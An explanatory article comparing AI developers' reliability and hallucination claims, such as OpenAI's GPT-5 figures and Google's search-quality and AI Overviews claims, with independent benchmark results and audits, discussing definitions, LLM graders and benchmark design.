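# How AI developers' reliability claims compare with later measured performance

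## What a reliability claim says and how outsiders test it

A *reliability claim* is a public statement by the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system about how often the system is accurate, safe or truthful. Such claims appear in advertising, product announcements and *system cards*, the documents that developers publish with new models to report their tests and safeguards. Many recent claims concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict likely text, and they sometimes produce *hallucinations*, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

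Academics, journalists, regulators and testing firms examine many of these systems after release. An *independent evaluation* is a test designed and run by people the developer doesn't control. It often uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that several systems can be tested on the same questions. The developer's claim can be hard to compare with the outsider's result because the two often measure different things.

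### Kinds of claim

Some claims give a number on a named test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions. Others compare a product with an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate 65% lower than its predecessor, o3. Some claims are absolute, so a single counterexample refutes them. For example, vendors sold legal research tools as "hallucination-free". Others are general assurances that no counterexample can refute, such as the statement in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that "we're working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable".

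A checkable claim has six parts: the system version, the task, the sample, the scoring rule, the comparison and the date. OpenAI's 65% figure has all six, though they take some effort to find. The version is gpt-5-thinking, the slower of the two main models in GPT-5. (The faster one, gpt-5-main, improved on its predecessor, GPT-4o, by only 26%.) The task was to answer users' prompts with web browsing enabled, and the sample was prompts that OpenAI considered representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The scoring rule was the share of factual claims in the replies that another AI model judged to contain a minor or major error. The comparison was with the latest version of o3, and the date was August 2025.

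A percentage reduction also doesn't show how high the error rate is. The chart behind the claim, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports errors in 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% by o3. In the faster pair of models, the rates are 9.6% for the newer model and 12.9% for the older one. Both newer models also made slightly fewer correct claims per reply than the models they replaced.

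### How a gap can arise without a lie

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), concluded that developers' specific statements about benchmark results are almost always correct, but their headlines often mislead. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan, who had used the models, still thought Opus was slightly better in practice, so the outdated comparison did little harm.

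Testing conditions can also differ between models. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, when prompted to reason step by step. Rival models were tested without that prompt, and under the same conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan suspected, but could not show, that GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four.

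A model's score can change just because the test's questions do. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its knowledge test. Most models then scored lower, although none had got worse, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The product being tested can also change. OpenAI's system card describes a router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers each prompt and keeps learning from users' behaviour, so an outsider who tests ChatGPT in November is not testing quite the same product that OpenAI tested in August.

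Definitions probably cause the most confusion. In the 65% claim, OpenAI used "hallucination rate" to mean the share of factual claims that contained errors. A few paragraphs later, it used the same term for the share of all questions that the model got wrong on a benchmark called SimpleQA. That rate was 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 46% for o3, a reduction of about 13%. The 65% and 13% reductions are both real. Other researchers redefine accuracy. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a justified refusal to answer as accurate, so the 96–98% accuracy it reports for its method can't be compared with scores on tests that credit only right answers.

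### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

*Accuracy*, in its usual sense, is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. *Abstention* is its declining to answer or saying that it does not know. For the *hallucination rate*, the most useful definition where a test scores abstention separately comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced Artificial Analysis's test. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions:

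$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The second formula excludes questions the system answered correctly, so it measures whether the system gives a wrong answer or declines to answer when it lacks the right one.

Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A gets 70 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 6. System B gets 50 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 45.

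| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 24 of 30 = 80% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| Right answers among those attempted | 74% | 91% |
| Points, if each error costs 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Points, if each error costs 3 | −2 | 35 |

Either developer can truthfully advertise its system as the more reliable. The better choice for a buyer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A is better where errors do little harm, as in a pub quiz, and B is better where they can do serious harm, as with drug doses. The two are nearly equal when an error does about as much harm as a right answer does good.

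Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, though it made almost three times as many errors. On the Artificial Analysis test in late 2026, a different model led on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

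A low hallucination rate is also easy to achieve. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a system that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36 models in their original ranking by net score. In practice, even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

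Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring by accuracy alone trains models to guess when unsure, because a guess might earn a point and an abstention never does. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. That is positive only when *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so its earlier, lower score was due more to caution than to lack of knowledge. They also tested four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic with stated penalties of 3 and 9. All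 four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

None of these measures covers *groundedness*, which is whether the sources a system cites support what it says. A chatbot can give the right date for a treaty but link to a page that doesn't mention the date. It can also repeat a mistake from a page it cites, which makes the answer grounded but false.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

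Many accuracy claims rest on SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Human annotators wrote each question to have a single indisputable answer. A second annotator answered every question independently, and the team kept only those where the two agreed. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of them, the team traced 28 mismatches to faults in the questions, and so estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is defective.

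The annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong, so SimpleQA is hard by design. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT misled its users on most everyday questions, and an improvement on SimpleQA does not translate directly into fewer errors in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues also left open whether the quality of a model's short answers predicts the quality of its long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions in isolation and inside longer requests. The models often gave the correct fact in one setting but not in the other.

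Google researchers found further defects in SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all the answers were dates. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The researchers allowed one question per source page, balanced the topics, and removed near-duplicates, questions on which sources conflicted, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. Because this cleaning made the test easier, they also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed.

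Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the corrected test, with 55.6 against 52.3 for GPT-5 on a score that combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. The same model had also led on OpenAI's original test, which makes it less likely that Google's corrections favored its own model. The selection of hard questions is a bigger concern. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower on the corrected set than on the original, and selecting questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude had failed probably explains part of the drop. The test also measures only memory. Models with search tools get nearly everything right, so readers can learn little from a SimpleQA Verified score about a chatbot that searches the web.

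A small change in instructions can alter what a test measures. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the SimpleQA Verified benchmark itself. When models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling every model that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should give its best guess, and the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a cleaner measure of what models know, but they no longer show which models decline to answer when unsure.

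### When one AI system grades another

Grading thousands of answers by hand for every new model is impractical, so SimpleQA uses a second language model as the grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

To find the replies that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read those whose grades varied most. Some of these replies gave numbers close to the reference answer. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333; the reference answer was 8,282, and the original grader marked the reply wrong. The revised test accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Grades also varied for replies that added extra information and for vague ones that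 might or might not count as an attempt. Under the new rules, a reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted.

A response can be correctly graded as an abstention and still mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, found false information in 11 of the 64 abstentions that researchers read. Users also cannot rely on a model's tone to tell right answers from wrong ones, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) contained no hedge.

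Grading is much harder without a reference answer. For its claim about ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had a model with web access pick out the factual claims in each reply and check them. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed. That may well be right, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a measured error rate of 4.5%. The comparison with o3 is more reliable than the error rate itself, provided that the grader errs about equally on both models. In OpenAI's separate test of long answers, o3 was both the grader and one of the models being compared.

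### What makes a claim credible

A reliability claim is more credible the more specific it is, the more easily outsiders can test it, and the more its developer stands to lose if it is false. OpenAI's 65% figure is specific but hard for outsiders to test, because they do not have ChatGPT's traffic and can only approximate it.

Publishing a benchmark's questions and answers solves that problem, but models may then memorise them, because developers train models on much of the internet. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct memorised answers from SimpleQA Verified. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend following the SAT, the American college admission exam, by keeping the questions secret and publishing how the test works and what it is meant to measure. They warn that private testers who also sell services to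 developers may shape their benchmarks to suit paying clients. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and withholds the rest. Across 86 models in October 2026, average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, so memorisation does not seem to have distorted that test much.

The hardest condition to meet is that a developer must stand to lose something if its claim is false. Vague assurances carry almost no such risk, since no test result contradicts them. Inflating a precise score on a public test is riskier, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Where rerunning is easy, developers' claims have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, matched those from independent runs. Where outsiders cannot rerun the test, the risk has to come from customers who can sue or regulators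 who can demand the evidence.

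## Google's claim to have cut low-quality search results by 45%

On 5 March 2024, Google began a *core update*, a broad revision of the systems that rank web pages, and forecast that search results would contain 40% less "low-quality, unoriginal content". The rollout finished on 19 April. A week later, Google raised the figure to 45% in a note added to its announcement, *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). Outsiders could not rerun the measurement behind the claim.

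Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management for Google Search, explained the two numbers in an interview that June, which Search Engine Land covered in *13 SEO takeaways from Google’s Elizabeth Tucker at SMX Advanced*. The 40% forecast came from a test environment, and the 45% came from several consistent measurements on live traffic after the rollout. The forecast was, if anything, slightly low, although both figures depend on Google's own definition of poor content.

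### What the 45% refers to

Google credited the 45% reduction to "the combination of this update and our previous efforts", which had begun in 2022. If the earlier work had already removed 30% of the poor content, for example, the March update needed to remove only about 21% of the remainder to reach 45%. Later statements were less precise. Search Engine Land's *Google March 2024 core update rollout is now complete* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that "the updates" had led to larger improvements than expected. The Decoder's *Google targets AI spam and low-quality content* reported that Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, spoke of a reduction of "up to" 40% in "unhelpful content".

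Google also didn't say what share of results was low-quality before the change, so the 45% cut could be a fall from 20% to 11%, which most users would notice, or from 1% to 0.55%, which almost nobody would.

The announcement described low-quality results only by example, such as sites built to match very specific searches and pages made to look as if they answer popular questions. When asked how Google defines low quality, Tucker pointed to the guidelines it gives to the people who rate its results. Those guidelines define low quality at length, but Google did not say which ratings counted towards the 45%. Of the six parts of a checkable claim, Google supplied the system version, the task (returning search results) and the date. It supplied the comparison and the scoring rule only in part, and did not supply the sample.

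### Raters and live experiments

About 16,000 people, employed by outside contractors, rate search results for Google, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). A typical task starts with a sample of a few hundred searches. For each result, a rater gives two grades:

- *Page Quality* runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose. Raters look at the effort, originality and skill behind the content and at the reputation of the site and its author.
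- *Needs Met* runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and measures how useful the result is for that search. An excellent page about the Turkish city of Batman fails if someone in California has typed "batman".

The 45% presumably concerns Page Quality, since originality belongs to the page and not to the search.

Raters also compare results with and without a proposed change side by side. Google then tries changes on real users, usually starting with 0.1% of them, and tracks clicks, abandoned searches and the time people take to choose a result. In 2023 it ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live experiments, which led to 4,781 launches, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

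Google's operation is large enough to have measured a 45% change, but its measurements have weaknesses. User behaviour is hard to interpret, because people who get poor results may search more for a while, as Tucker acknowledged in Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals Its Methods For Measuring Search Quality*. Google also uses raters' grades both to improve its ranking systems and to judge whether they have improved, so the systems may come to match raters' preferences better than users'.

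Slides from the US Department of Justice (2023) in its antitrust case against Google show two more problems. Google's expert witness testified that the company had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile results, so the ratings may not describe what people see on a desktop computer. A 2020 exhibit discussed why two comparisons of Google with Microsoft's Bing gave very different answers. In one, Bing had no access to the user's location, which made Google look much better. In the other, both had the location, but Bing's results included maps and listings while Google's were plain links.

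Google had made a similar claim before the 45% figure. In 2022 it said that it had cut irrelevant results by more than half in seven years, again based on internal rater data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Reduced Irrelevant Search Results By 50%* (2022).

### Two studies from before the update

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) can't be used to test the claim, because its data end in September 2023. Critics of Google's results cited this study most readily in early 2024. The study, which had European Commission funding, ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. It collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022.

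Their main measure was *affiliate links*, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys. On average, 29% of the pages from Startpage had such links, compared with 42% for Bing and 2.35% in a large collection of popular web pages. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more of these links and more repetitive language. Spam sites often disappeared from the results after Google's updates, but pages with many affiliate links gradually returned between updates. Over the whole year, Google's results came to contain somewhat less affiliate spam, while the text in all the search engines' results became more repetitive.

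*It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reported Google's response that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of searches Google handles daily. Google added that the study itself showed it improving and doing better than its rivals. Both points are correct. But Bevendorff and colleagues chose product reviews deliberately, because that is where sites have the strongest motive to game the rankings, and a company that wants to show progress against spam should expect to be tested there. The study's measure is weaker than its choice of product reviews. An honest, careful review can also carry affiliate links, and the two researchers who sorted the most common sites into categories such as "magazine", "review farm" and "spam" agreed only 76% of the time.

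The technical report *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) is less directly relevant to Google's claim. It measured how high Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ranked in three search engines' results for 1,467 common questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. Its average rank was 1.9 on Bing, 2.8 on Google and 3.6 on Apple's search. The authors acknowledge that treating Stack Overflow as the best source is an imperfect assumption. It penalises a search engine for putting Python's official documentation first, and Apple's search put that documentation first more often than any other site. The data also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether Google was getting better or worse.

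### The audit that spans the update

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a before-and-after test. The researchers, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, gathered 1.4 million different searches from links that people had posted on social media between 2006 and 2023. They ran each one on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates in that time.

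They graded each page of results by averaging the quality scores, from 0 to 1, of the websites on it, using an existing list of scores for 11,519 sites. The overall average rose from 0.782 to 0.792. They concluded that the updates had no large effect on average quality, but noted that the average might hide bigger changes for some searches.

The 1% improvement that Robertson and colleagues observed is consistent with Google's 45% figure, because the first is a change in the average score of all results and the second is a change in the number of low-quality ones. Suppose that 4% of results come from bad sites that score 0.3 and that the rest score 0.8, for an average of 0.780. If Google replaces 45% of the bad results with ordinary ones, the average rises to 0.789, an increase of about 1%.

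Their count of bad result pages is a better comparison. The share of searches whose results averaged 0.5 or less fell by 24% in total, from 0.83% to 0.72% and then to 0.63%. The researchers also trained a model to recognise the kind of results on which Google had placed quality warnings. By that measure, the share of bad pages fell from 1.16% to 0.44%, then rose to 0.72%. So between March and September 2024, the period that should show most of the core update's effect, the first measure fell by an eighth and the second rose by more than half. Some of this difference may come from the model, which was trained on the October 2023 results and may have been less accurate on later ones.

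None of these numbers matches Google's claim closely enough to confirm or contradict it:

- The first crawl took place in October 2023, when Google had been working on the problem for more than a year, so the audit missed much of the "previous efforts".
- The searches came from social media posts, some of them many years old, and do not represent what people look up today.
- The scores apply to whole websites. One of Google's targets in 2024 was poor third-party material on respected sites, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site, and removing it would not raise a website score at all. A list of 11,519 sites will also miss many of the obscure ones that spammers set up.

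My reading of the evidence would be different if the audit had found bad results becoming more common on every measure.

The same audit also found a change that Google had not advertised. Since 2022, Google had placed a banner above some results, warning that there weren't "many great results" for the search. The banner appeared on 301 of the 1.4 million searches (0.021%) in October 2023, on 0.015% in March 2024, and on none in September 2024. Robertson and colleagues think Google probably discontinued it around August.

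The banner disappeared even though the results had not improved. Among searches that had carried it in both earlier crawls, average website quality fell slightly, from 0.627 to 0.619. One of these searches still had the same top result, an article claiming that the authorities had designed Covid lockdowns to provoke protests. The banner had never been a dependable signal. When the researchers repeated the 301 searches every few hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next round. But it was one of the few public signs of how Google judged its own results, and anyone using it to track quality would have concluded in September that the problem was solved.

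### What Google would have had to publish

To test the 45% figure, an outsider would first need to know which ratings made a result "low-quality, unoriginal", which edition of the guidelines was in force, and whether Google gave more weight to results higher on the page. The edition matters because Google revised the sections on low-quality pages in January 2025, a change covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*. The September 2025 edition (Google, 2025) has a section on pages made with little effort, originality or added value. That section is the closest thing to a published definition, but Google may have used a different one in 2024.

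The outsider would also need the rate of poor results before and after, the starting date, and the way Google chose its searches, including their countries, languages and devices. Sample size matters too, because a small sample gives a wide margin of error. If 2% of results were poor at the start and Google rated ten results for each of 300 searches, it would find about 60 poor results before and 33 after. That is a 45% drop, but the 95% margin of error would run from roughly 16% to 64%. To distinguish 45% from the forecast 40%, Google would need about 7,000 searches in each round. It has more than enough raters for that and may well have used a larger sample, but it did not publish a margin of error, which would have shown whether the sample was large enough.

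Even with all this information, nobody outside Google could repeat the "before" measurement. Researchers can often rerun an old language model on an old benchmark, but the Google Search of 2022 no longer exists, and neither do many of the pages it returned. In the audit, only about a third of the links for a given search still appeared in the next crawl. For an independent check, Google would have had to save the result pages from both dates and let outside raters grade them without knowing which date each page came from.

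Google reasonably objects to some kinds of openness. Tucker said in the Search Engine Land interview that bad actors exploit the company's explanations of how its ranking signals work. But publishing rating totals and old result pages would reveal much less than describing the signals. Searches can also contain personal information, which Google could handle by removing rare searches or by giving only vetted researchers access.

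Outsiders could still start collecting results now to test Google's next claim, but this has become harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises trade-press reports that, since September 2026, Google has served altered result pages to software it suspects of tracking rankings. Ahrefs, a company that sells such tracking, put the affected share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. In the 2024 audit, fewer than 1% of result pages fell below the researchers' quality threshold, so the altered pages could easily hide the change a new audit was trying to measure.

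## Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. Google introduced them to all users in the United States in May 2024, and they now reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Outsiders can test these summaries more easily than search rankings, because each summary contains statements that a researcher can save and check, and most link to pages that should support those statements.

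### How Google makes a summary

Google's systems first determine whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), they are designed to show one where it would add to the ordinary results and where confidence in its quality is high, and to avoid highly sensitive or dangerous topics. A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then works with the ranking systems and Google's database of facts to find relevant pages and summarise them, with links. Google can also run several related searches for one question. When it brought Gemini 3 to search, Google said it would run more of these searches and send the hardest questions to the new model.

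Because the model works from retrieved pages, it depends less on what it memorised in training. But it can still misread a good page, trust a bad one, or add a detail that appears on none of them. When someone asked in what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included him, and answered that there was no record of his induction. This example comes from a New York Times article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

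Google sometimes generates a summary and then hides it. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found 157 hidden summaries in the code of result pages about pregnancy and baby care. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the summaries that users could see. So Google's filter removes some bad answers, and a test of visible summaries measures the model and the filter together.

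### What Google claimed in May 2024

Soon after the launch, users shared screenshots of summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google replied that many other screenshots were fake, but admitted that some odd and inaccurate summaries had appeared. It also made several claims about the feature's reliability.

Google's first claim was that tests showed AI Overviews had an accuracy rate "on par with" that of featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google had long shown above its results. Google gave no figure for either feature and did not say how it defined accuracy or which searches it used. The claim would be true whether both features were right 99% or 70% of the time.

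Google also said that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the ways that other language model products might. This claim is hard to refute because "generally" allows for exceptions and Google didn't name the other products. Google's stated reason, that it had built the feature to show only information "backed up by top web results", is easier to test. Google repeated both points in March 2025.

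The only number Google gave was that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. Violations are content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, so a wrong date for a museum's opening would not count. If 9% of summaries contained a wrong answer, 630,000 of every 7 million summaries would be wrong, and Google's figure could still be correct. The figure also covers only the violations Google found, and it counts each query once, however many people typed it.

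### How often the answers are right

The best-known test of accuracy came from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, including models that detect hallucinations. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi ran the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual benchmark, through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) reports that Google made Gemini 3 the default model for the summaries between the two tests. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

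A summary counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, regardless of what else it said. Oumi analysed only searches in which every link pointed to a specific passage that it could find, and its write-up does not include the number of searches that remained. The percentages may therefore be based on considerably fewer than 4,326 summaries.

Google's own tests suggest that web search greatly reduces errors. The Miami Herald version of the article reports that Google found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time without search. That figure matches the 72.1% accuracy that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. If it is the same result, the 28% includes questions the model declined to answer. The question sets also differ, so the fall from 28% to 9% only roughly measures the benefit of search.

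The article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour is much weaker. It is based on more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would give about 51 million wrong answers. But the calculation assumes that every search produces a summary. Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7% of the trending searches they ran, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million. The calculation also assumes that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA's deliberately difficult questions.

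### Whether the links support the summaries

Oumi also checked whether each summary's links supported it. In October, 37% of the correct answers came in summaries that were not fully supported. By February the share had risen to 56%, so Google's answers had become more accurate but harder to verify. Of all the February summaries, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

One possible explanation is that the newer model made more statements per summary, giving each summary more chances to include an unsupported one. Oumi published only one rate for individual claims (67% supported), so readers can't tell how much of the change came from longer answers. The model may also have relied on passages or pages that Google did not link to, which would not help a user who wanted to check a statement.

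Xu and colleagues, whose work had some funding from the US National Science Foundation, used much more ordinary searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending topics and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split 7,491 of these into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

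- For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. One summary said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources named. Such a claim may still be true.
- For 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

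The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims may be too high. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from summaries that cited at least one such page. If those pages had supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather reports caused a smaller problem, because forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

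Even 5.3% is inconsistent with Google's statement that it built the feature to show only information backed up by top web results, if that statement describes how the feature performs and not just how Google meant it to work. "Top web results" also has to be read loosely, because nearly 30% of the sites that the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Those sites were, if anything, slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear there, so the problem is more with Google's description than with its choice of sources.

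### Why one study found 56% and the other 11%

Oumi's 56% is a share of summaries, and the 11% found by Xu and colleagues is a share of claims. Their summaries averaged about 13 claims each. As an illustration, suppose that every claim had an 89% chance of being supported and that errors were independent. The share of summaries with every claim supported would then be

$$0.89^{13} \approx 0.22$$

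so 78% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. In reality errors tend to cluster, with several in one summary and none in the next. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of summaries were fully supported, which leaves 58.1% with at least one unsupported claim. That is very close to Oumi's result.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches |
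| Text checked | The passages that the links pointed to | The full text of the cited pages |
| Claims not supported | 33% | 11% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 56% of those with a correct answer | 58% |

The close match in the last row is partly luck, because the studies disagree by a factor of three about individual claims. They checked claims against different amounts of text, which probably explains some of the gap. If a linked passage gives a singer's birthplace and the next paragraph gives her birth date, Oumi's method would mark the date as unsupported and the other method would not. SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure than trending topics, which many sites have just covered. The 11% figure is the better estimate for a user willing to read the whole page, but Oumi's 33% may be closer for one who reads only the passage that opens when they click.

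### Objections to the Oumi test

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", according to the Miami Herald. He first objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, which is true and matters more as scores rise. SimpleQA's creators estimated that about 3% of the questions are defective. If Google was marked wrong on all of them, its true error rate in February would be about 6% rather than 9%, so faults in the test could account for a third of the apparent errors. These faults would not explain the improvement since October, because the questions were the same, and they have little to do with whether links support a summary.

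Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about 3 points of each other. This is weak evidence that SimpleQA's faults don't matter, because Google also favoured harder questions when it removed defective ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the scores. Some of the errors are certainly real, though. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening in May 1986. One of the cited pages, a Wikipedia article, gave both years.

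Adriance also said that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". He is right, so 9% can't be taken as the error rate for everyday searches. The objection is weaker against the groundedness findings, because Xu and colleagues used popular searches and still found an unsupported claim in most summaries. However, their sample isn't typical either, since just over half of the searches were about sport.

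Other critics asked how one AI system can reliably grade another. Oumi had GPT-5 judge the answers and its own model, HallOumi++, judge whether sources supported them. People checked a small sample of the verdicts, including 25 summaries with correct answers, and found few mistakes. Oumi has not released HallOumi++, so outsiders can't repeat the check. In an independent test, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared the public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of them, the coders thought the source supported the statement and HallOumi did not. If HallOumi++ is similarly strict, Oumi's figures for unsupported claims are too high.

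The xAI model that Xu and colleagues used as a grader did better. It matched the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims and erred in Google's favor on the other two. AI grading therefore seems a good reason to doubt Oumi's 33%, but not to doubt the finding that most summaries contain something their links don't support.

None of these measures shows whether the sources themselves are right. The advice about eating rocks came from a satirical article that a geology software company had republished, and the summary correctly linked to it. More recently, the journalist Thomas Germain published a post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. Google replied that most such examples come from searches that people wouldn't really make. It also warns under each summary that AI can make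 mistakes, but a German court has held it liable for false answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Are the summaries "on par" with featured snippets?

Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, which is the comparison closest to the one Google chose. They ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025, with funding from Swiss and Finnish research foundations. Google showed an AI Overview on 84% of the result pages and a featured snippet on about a third. Both appeared on 322 pages, and they were inconsistent with each other on 33% of those.

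This figure describes 322 searches, not 1,508. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six pages. Most of the rest were differences in numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, or in the conditions attached to advice. The disagreements can still matter. On one page, the two features gave conflicting advice about eating feta during pregnancy, which can carry a risk of a dangerous infection.

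Inconsistency between the two features also does not show which one was wrong. Two equally accurate features could disagree often if they made different mistakes, so the result neither supports nor undermines Google's claim. The researchers' other comparisons were mixed. Among the most frequently cited sites, low-credibility ones such as social media and online shops made up 17% of the summaries' sources and 9% of the snippets'. But human coders rated 97% of summaries highly relevant to the search, compared with 89% of snippets, and 11% of summaries suggested consulting a medical professional, compared with 7% of snippets.

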